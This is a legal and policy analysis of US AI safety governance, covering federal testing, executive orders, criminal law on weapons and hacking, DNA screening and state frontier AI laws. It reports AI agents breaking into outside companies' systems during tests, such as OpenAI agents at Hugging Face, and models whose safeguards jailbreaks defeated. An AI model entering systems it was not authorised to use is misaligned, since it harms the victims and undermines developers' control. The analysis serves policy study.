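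CAISI's testers give a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer system or solving a laboratory problem, and compare its results with those of earlier models. They also try to defeat its safeguards. In November 2024 the institute reported on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had tested with its British counterpart. Publicly known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its refusals, defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had released the model a month earlier, and the institute had no power to delay the release.

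Testing works better when the company wants to fix what the testers find. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

CAISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. In autumn 2025 it reported that the most secure model it had tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. However, CAISI had no power to withdraw the model.

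Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute for fiscal year 2024, while Britain started its counterpart with £100 million. CAISI cannot demand a model, fine a company or block a release. Because it has no statute of its own, a commerce secretary could close it as easily as Lutnick renamed it. Several bills in Congress would give it one.

### The June 2026 security order, step by step

The June order grew out of alarm about Claude Mythos's skill at finding software flaws. Anthropic held back the model's public release and gave a preview to 150 organizations and experts in cyber defense, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, attributes the rejection to concerns that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly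 raised. Breaking Defense reports that the rejected version envisioned a 90-day preview for the government, while the signed order allows 30 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two texts nearly identical.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which contains its central provisions, gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA is the Pentagon's codebreaking and signals intelligence agency, and CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks. The three agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

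The threshold measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent.

The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building a model. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but it provides no appeal and creates no right enforceable in court. It doesn't mention CAISI, the civilian office that already tests models. The three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, along with other officials, but CAISI has no formal say over which models cross the threshold.

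Once the NSA has designated a model, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The 30 days count back from the partner release, not the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on October 1 and to everyone on November 1, the government's access could start on September 1, two months before the public gets the model. If the developer skips the partner stage, the order gives no clear date to count back from. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three. The order does not provide for delaying release if the government finds something alarming during its preview.

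Section 2 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs should go out first. This matters because a model like Mythos can find flaws much faster than engineers can fix them. The section also directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This may be the most valuable part of the order for civil security, because it improves defenses even against attackers who use a model that no American official has examined.

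The last clause of section 3 disclaims any authority to create a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. It has little legal effect, because the president could not have created such a license without a statute. The disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, so the Commerce Department could still require an export license for the same model.

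### What has happened since August

The voluntary framework was due by August 1, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes. In early August the White House reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it. Smaller labs objected, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

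Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because publishing it would show attackers which abilities worry the NSA and let developers train models to score below the threshold. Those concerns do not justify withholding the framework, which sets the terms on which a company submits a model. The June order classified only the benchmarking process, so officials chose to keep those terms from the public. A large developer can learn them in a meeting at the White House, but a start-up may not know whom to ask. Outsiders also cannot check whether any company has declined to take part.

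Companies have nonetheless shared serious findings with the government. In early December the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies seriously threatened the cryptography that protects confidential information, though it saw no immediate and widespread danger. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that their findings had prompted the warning. The Hungarian news site 444 reported in *Az OpenAI és az Anthropic szerint az ő felfedezéseik miatt adott ki* (2026) that each company found its vulnerabilities independently while testing unreleased models. The episode shows cooperation working well, but it is weak evidence for the June order in particular, because Anthropic was already sharing Mythos with defenders before Trump signed the order.

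### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk signed for AI developers, and Jensen Huang signed for the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence in general. Trump signed a separate order that day telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies.

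The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological, chemical and other threats. An internal team must check that the controls work, and an independent board committee must oversee them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Each company also promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls operate as intended, so a company whose controls work perfectly could still decide to release a dangerous model.

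In the text that The Tribune quotes, the companies also promise controls to keep their models from hacking or from entering computer systems in ways nobody intended. This covers models that break into a system without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, which the June order does not address. But none of the accord's four commitments requires a company to tell the government or the victim about a break-in. Hiring outside evaluators also carries risk. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a safety test, and Nolan cites a report that a mistake by the outside testing firm had given the model internet access.

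Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements and no court can enforce it, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Several executives attended the meeting without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft had accepted federal testing in May under a separate arrangement.

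### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force must report to Trump and his chief of staff within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

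The Super Intelligence Force has a broader remit than the June order. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will examine risks to finance, energy, transportation, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biosecurity. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that it will also review how federal agencies learn about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and recommend improvements to the government's response, including under existing law. The Force's reported charter raises the question the accord avoided of whether the law should require AI labs to notify the government of such incidents.

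Clayton expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and he has pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, and the Federal Reserve. His comparison leaves out the main reason those models work, which is that Congress has given the agencies enforcement powers. A bank listens to a Federal Reserve examiner partly because the Federal Reserve can issue orders and impose fines. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a similar criticism, telling CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorization. The Force can recommend a reporting duty, but Congress would have to enact a general one.

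### Arguments over the voluntary approach

Supporters of the voluntary approach can fairly point to its speed. The White House had a framework to show companies about two months after Trump signed the June order, while the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 never took effect. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers that no private auditor knows, and a company may be franker with a tester who cannot punish it. BGR calls the voluntary framework a "workable starting point". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, supports the accord because companies choose their own auditors without a government licensing system, and because an audit can find a bad procedure before it hurts anyone.

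Critics make two complaints that appear to contradict each other. The first is that companies can refuse without consequence. Cato asks what would happen if a new lab ignored the accord, which provides no answer. Careful developers are likely to join, but reckless ones, whose models most need examining, can stay away. The second complaint is that the scheme is not really voluntary. The German technology site Heise describes the companies as "voluntold" in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

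Both complaints can be right, because no public rule sets out the consequences of refusal. One company may face none, while another may lose a contract or an export license because an official is annoyed. Although the secret benchmark is defensible, this uncertainty is not, because it gives careless companies too little reason to cooperate and careful ones no protection against arbitrary demands.

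### When voluntary testing becomes binding in practice

The simplest way to make a voluntary standard binding is to put it in a contract. In 2015 NIST published recommendations for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. The Pentagon wrote them into its contracts, and defense contractors had to comply by the end of 2017. An agency could similarly refuse to buy any model that the developer had not submitted to CAISI or the NSA. A contractor that broke a contract that requires this could lose it or face a lawsuit.

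Procurement law limits what the government can demand this way. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Atlanta found that Biden had probably exceeded his authority under that law when he required contractors' workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A clause about testing the product an agency is buying is much easier to defend than one about the private health of a supplier's staff. A clause covering every model a supplier sells to anyone would be harder to justify.

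Agencies can also press a company without a contract. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, mentions public reporting that the White House and industry tried to restrict models with strong hacking abilities to a limited number of organizations. Cato cites export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example of a de facto market ban. Pressure of this kind is hard to fight in court because a phone call from an official often leaves a company with no written rule to challenge, and the company may need that official's goodwill the following month. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats against private parties to suppress speech, but this would help only a company that could prove the threat and connect it to speech.

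The accord gives the government more leverage over the companies that signed it. Cato notes that the FTC might punish a company that breaks a public promise, and Ferguson, who leads the FTC, also helps lead the Force. The FTC would have a fairly simple case against a signatory that told customers it had an outside auditor but never hired one. But it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", because the accord does not define the word.

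Voluntary testing can therefore become nearly compulsory for a company that sells to the government, needs export licenses or has signed the accord. The officials in office will largely determine what the company must do, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that officials may use their leverage to remove safety restrictions as well as to add them. An American start-up with no federal customers risks much less by refusing, and a foreign developer such as DeepSeek can ignore the arrangement.

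## Federal law on weapons, hacking and critical infrastructure

Federal testing is voluntary for developers, but criminal law applies to everyone. It is a federal crime to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or to break into someone else's computer, with or without the help of AI. Federal agencies also control some of the materials that weapon makers need and set security rules for some of the industries that hackers attack.

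### Weapons crimes

The FBI investigates crimes involving weapons of mass destruction, and the Justice Department prosecutes them. The main biological weapons statute, 18 U.S.C. § 175, makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. The statute also covers attempts, so the FBI can act before a weapon is finished. A lesser offense, punishable by up to ten years, covers knowingly possessing a type or quantity of agent that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

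The chemical weapons statute, 18 U.S.C. § 229, bans making, possessing or using a chemical weapon and helping anyone else to do so. The Supreme Court limited its reach in *Bond v. United States* (2014), ruling that it did not cover an ordinary local assault by a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's doorknob, car and mailbox. Minor poisonings therefore remain largely a matter for the states.

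The Atomic Energy Act bars private persons from making or possessing an atomic weapon, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian use of the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb. Nuclear law is unusual because it also controls knowledge. Data on the design of atomic weapons count as "Restricted Data" unless the government declassifies them, and the definition makes no exception for a private person who worked them out alone. Read literally, the definition could cover a bomb design that a chatbot produced. The attorney general can also ask a judge to stop a disclosure before it happens. The courts have never settled how far the Restricted Data rule applies to private work, and no similar rule makes privately produced knowledge about pathogens or nerve agents secret from the start.

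### When AI assistance becomes a crime

Asking a chatbot how to grow anthrax bacteria and spread them through a building is generally not a crime. The user commits a crime when he intends to make a weapon and takes a substantial step toward it, for example by ordering a culture and the equipment to grow it. Prosecutors could then use his chat logs to prove his intent. If he had no human accomplice, they could not charge him with conspiracy, which requires an agreement between at least two people.

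Two statutes could apply to the people who supplied the help. 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) makes it a crime to distribute information on making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that the information be used for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient intends to use it for one. 18 U.S.C. § 2339A makes it a crime to provide services or expert advice knowing that they will help someone prepare a listed terrorism offense, including biological and chemical weapons crimes. Just Security explains that most ordinary criminal statutes require that the defendant knew the facts that made the conduct criminal, but not that the defendant knew it was illegal.

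A developer does not meet that standard merely by knowing that some of its millions of users may be dangerous. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court held that social media companies' knowledge that the Islamic State used their platforms was not enough to show that they had aided one of its attacks. A developer could meet the standard if its employees read a flagged conversation, concluded that the user was planning an attack and kept serving him. They would then have the necessary knowledge, and a company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit within their jobs and partly for its benefit.

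This rule gives developers a reason not to review conversations, because a company that reviews them is more likely to learn something incriminating. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only when a person believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that never set up a review team might not meet that test.

Prosecutors have an easier case against people who supply materials. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, after using an AI chat program to research explosives, according to investigators. The Justice Department charged an acquaintance with providing material support to terrorists for sending him ammonium nitrate, but it did not charge the company behind the chat program.

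### Pathogens and synthetic DNA

The Federal Select Agent Program controls about 60 of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs it with the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service. A laboratory must register before it holds a listed agent, and the FBI checks the background of everyone with access. Unregistered possession can bring up to five years in prison. The rules also cover genetic material that can by itself produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so an amateur who assembled such a genome from mail-order DNA would break the law.

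Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA online, and they can print it themselves with a benchtop machine. Many suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers, but no federal statute requires them to. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, complains that a company that skips the checks may win the order. He adds that most screening software compares orders with known pathogens, so it may miss a sequence that AI has redesigned to do the same damage.

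The federal DNA screening standard was due to change on October 13, 2026, from screening sequences by what they resemble to screening them by what they do. But *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the guidance suppliers needed had not appeared by October 2.

On November 5 the administration issued a national policy that makes screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal research funding. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which have to verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, with the last stage due about mid-October 2027.

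The bioengineer Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but other experts pointed out gaps. Screening applies only to sequences of 50 bases or more, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers new machines but not the many already in laboratories, whose makers may offer trade-ins but do not have to. NIST must do much of the work without enough money.

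The most serious gap is that the policy does not bind buyers without federal funding. An attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen everyone. Suppliers may screen all buyers to avoid running two ordering systems, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American market-access rules to encourage screening abroad. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress can close the gap with existing legislative text. One candidate is S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

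### Hacking law and the missing intruder

The main federal hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, which the FBI and the Secret Service enforce. Its broadest offense is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information. A "protected computer" includes practically anything connected to the internet. A separate offense covers intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage.

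An AI agent that uses stolen passwords to copy a company's files does everything on that list except, perhaps, form an intention that the law recognizes. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites the law professor Paul Ohm's testimony at a Senate hearing. Ohm said that accounts of the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession in it if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But an agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors can't charge it and have to show that a human being had the required intent.

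*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary, attributes the problem to the law's assumption that a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. The legislative history supports that reading. In 1986 Congress changed the required mental state for this kind of access from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to exclude careless and mistaken entry.

Justice Department policy similarly requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current statute.

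In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread to thousands of computers and crashed many of them. He said he had not meant to cause damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the program to enter computers he had no right to use. A programmer therefore cannot escape liability merely because the software chose its own targets. But OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to contain them, and nobody has shown that an employee intended them to enter Hugging Face.

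Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, thinks this defense weakens with each incident. After the second or third break-in, he argues, a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents could do. His argument is persuasive as an account of recklessness, but knowing that a test might go wrong is different from intending the break-in. Knowledge would satisfy the statute only if the company knew that a break-in was practically certain, and most tests do not end in one.

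One CFAA offense covers reckless damage. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a legal alert by lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggests that a company could be exposed to liability if it deliberately disabled safety guardrails while leaving a connection to the outside. That describes the OpenAI test fairly well. However, the access that led to the damage must still be intentional. Civil suits under the Act face the same difficulty because they require a violation. Congress also barred suits under the Act for negligent software design, and a developer would certainly cite that clause.

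A company can be criminally liable for what its people do, but an AI agent is not an employee. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes that corporate guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. A prosecutor could still find such intent in some cases. An engineer might tell an agent to get a file by any means, knowing that the file is on another company's server. Federal law treats a person who willfully causes a criminal act as if he had committed it himself. Staff might also notice an agent inside someone else's network and let it continue, which would make it much harder to call the rest of the intrusion an accident.

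A company also has a weaker defense when its agent goes where the company designed it to go. In March 2026 a federal district court relied on the CFAA to bar the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon customers shop (Wu 2026). Perplexity knew where its agent was going, and Amazon had told it to stop. A trial court's order does not bind other judges, and prosecutors can learn little from the case about an agent that escapes from a test.

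Federal officials have focused on people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes. The June 2026 security order directed the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and named the statutes on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud, according to Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management*. In September, FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). At that point, the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into the companies' break-ins.

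NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the Super Intelligence Force has since planned a committee to coordinate the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies. The committee might produce a different policy, but California acted first when its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

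### Who must defend infrastructure

CISA, the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security, has little authority over private companies. It publishes warnings, scans networks for weaknesses and sends experts to operators who ask for them. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw. It can also subpoena an internet provider to learn who owns a vulnerable device, but it cannot make the owner fix the device. Its only program that set binding security standards, which covered high-risk chemical plants, lapsed in 2023.

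Advice can still be useful, particularly to a small utility with no security staff. But the government has been using CISA less than it could. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the administration left the agency out of the Super Intelligence Force, and that experts expect this to hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

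Binding rules come from the agencies that regulate particular industries, and coverage is uneven.

| Sector | Federal regulator | Binding cybersecurity rules |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage power grid | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Yes, but most local distribution lines fall outside them |
| Pipelines | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Yes, for operators that the TSA designates as critical |
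| Banks | Federal Reserve and other banking agencies | Yes, and examiners check compliance |
| Airlines and airports | TSA, with the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft | Yes |
| Ports and ships | Coast Guard | Yes, phasing in since July 2025 |
| Hospitals | Department of Health and Human Services | Yes, for electronic patient records |
| Drinking water | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Larger systems must assess risks and plan for emergencies, with no required minimum defenses |
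| Food and agriculture | No cybersecurity regulator | None for the sector |
| Information technology | No cybersecurity regulator | None for the sector |

The electric grid has some of the strictest rules. A private body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes standards that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves. In 2019 the corporation fined one utility group $10 million for 127 violations. Pipelines had only voluntary guidelines until the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021. The Transportation Security Administration then used its emergency powers to impose requirements within weeks, which shows that an agency can act quickly when a statute already gives it the power.

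The statute covering water systems is weaker, and the EPA's attempt to use it for cybersecurity failed. In March 2023 the agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, a federal appeals court blocked the instruction, and the EPA withdrew it that October. The objection to the cost was reasonable because small utilities can't easily afford better defenses, but that also makes them easy targets for an attacker who can use an AI model to find flaws easily.

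The administration's Super Intelligence Force has now urged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defenses AI overwhelms, Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. Officials suggested limiting liability for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage companies to report attacks, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg. Leniency is sensible for a bank that kept its software patched and was hit by an attack nobody had seen before. But a blanket exemption would also protect a company that had ignored known flaws for years, and it would weaken the few binding rules that exist.

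### No duty on the developer

These laws apply mostly to the last steps before harm, when someone acquires a pathogen, enters a network or leaves a control system exposed. None of them requires the developer of a general-purpose model to test it for dangerous abilities before release, protect it from theft, or withhold it if the tests find them.

Congress had good reasons to write these laws this way. Almost everyone who asks a model about microbiology or network security has a lawful purpose, and a broad ban on dangerous knowledge would also cover textbooks. Dangerous materials are scarcer than knowledge, so controlling them burdens fewer people. Material controls also work when the attacker uses an open-weight model that no developer can switch off. Extending DNA screening to every buyer would therefore probably do more good than raising sentences that are already severe. The Decoder's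 *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have asked Congress to make screening mandatory. They are right, though the request also suits them because the duty would fall on another industry.

Criminal punishment is a weaker defense. It does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or a hacker in a country that will not extradite him, and it is of little use against an AI agent that nobody told to attack. If an agent escapes from a laboratory and enters a bank's systems, federal examiners can demand to know why the bank's defenses failed, but no federal regulator has the same routine authority over the laboratory.

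## What the state frontier AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that puts duties on AI developers. All three laws rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a plan for managing severe risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

California was the first state to enact a frontier AI law. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

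New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with text much closer to that of California's law, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Illinois law adds independent audits, which begin in 2028.

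### Who the laws cover and which harms count

The thresholds are the same in all three states. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure the Commerce Department used in its abandoned 2024 reporting rule. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model, or started to, and together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

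A start-up that has spent heavily on training but sells little is therefore a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but it does not need a safety plan. All three statutes also reserve their main civil penalties for large developers, so a smaller one that ignores its duties does not face them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states an intent to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That justifies giving those companies fewer duties, but it is a poor reason to attach no penalty to the duties they do have.

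The computing threshold has a different weakness, because developers may find ways to build a dangerous model with less computation. California's lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

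"Catastrophic risk" also has the same core definition in each state. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
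- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

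The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. If an AI agent stole $10 million from each of 200 banks, the losses would total $2 billion, but the developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident far below the threshold.

### Safety frameworks, release reports and internal use

The central duty of a large developer is to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which gives the state a better argument against a vague document.

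Under the state laws, each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and must then comply with them. No state sets the safety standard itself. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, which is a real improvement on the White House accord, but it also gives companies an incentive to promise little.

A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. None of the laws requires it to publish the change before acting on it, so a developer could drop a commitment, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its justification four weeks later. An attorney general would probably argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, but no court has decided the question.

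Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, with no waiting period between the two. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

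"Deploying" means making a model available to a third party for use, but does not include sharing it mainly for evaluation. A company can therefore give a model to federal testers without publishing anything. A release to banks and power companies under the June 2026 security order looks more like deployment, because those partners would use the model to defend their systems. If so, the report would be due when the partners get access rather than when the public does.

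The laws also cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because an agent can escape before anyone outside the company has access to it. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose the other schedule itself, while in New York the state must agree to it. The developer has to summarize only the assessments it makes, but its framework must explain how it assesses these risks.

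Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer breaks the law by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

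### The three laws side by side

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statement from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
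| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers |
| Report on or before release | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Internal use | Regular risk summaries to the state | Same | Same |
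| Disclosure statement and fee | None | Renewed at least every two years | Renewed at least every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the AI law | Yes | None | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
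| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a core template that the three states share, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The template better describes what a company must write, since one framework and one release report, drafted to the strictest wording, could satisfy all three states. The administration is a patchwork, with three agencies, two fees and different deadlines.

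Despite these differences, a company can comply with all three states' laws, because no state forbids what another requires. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. All three states require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California and New York can accept an equivalent federal standard in place of their own incident reporting requirements, but not their other requirements. Illinois can accept one in place of its whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. A federal reporting rule without audits could therefore reduce developers' work in California and New York but not in Illinois.

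### Whistleblowers

State officials will often depend on a developer's own staff to learn that its published framework is untrue. California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting a danger or violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate, and may not punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

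A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except those a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This rule helps employees because an employer can usually find some other complaint about a worker.

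An engineer outside the safety team has less protection. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees who report legal violations, but releasing a dangerous model might not break any law.

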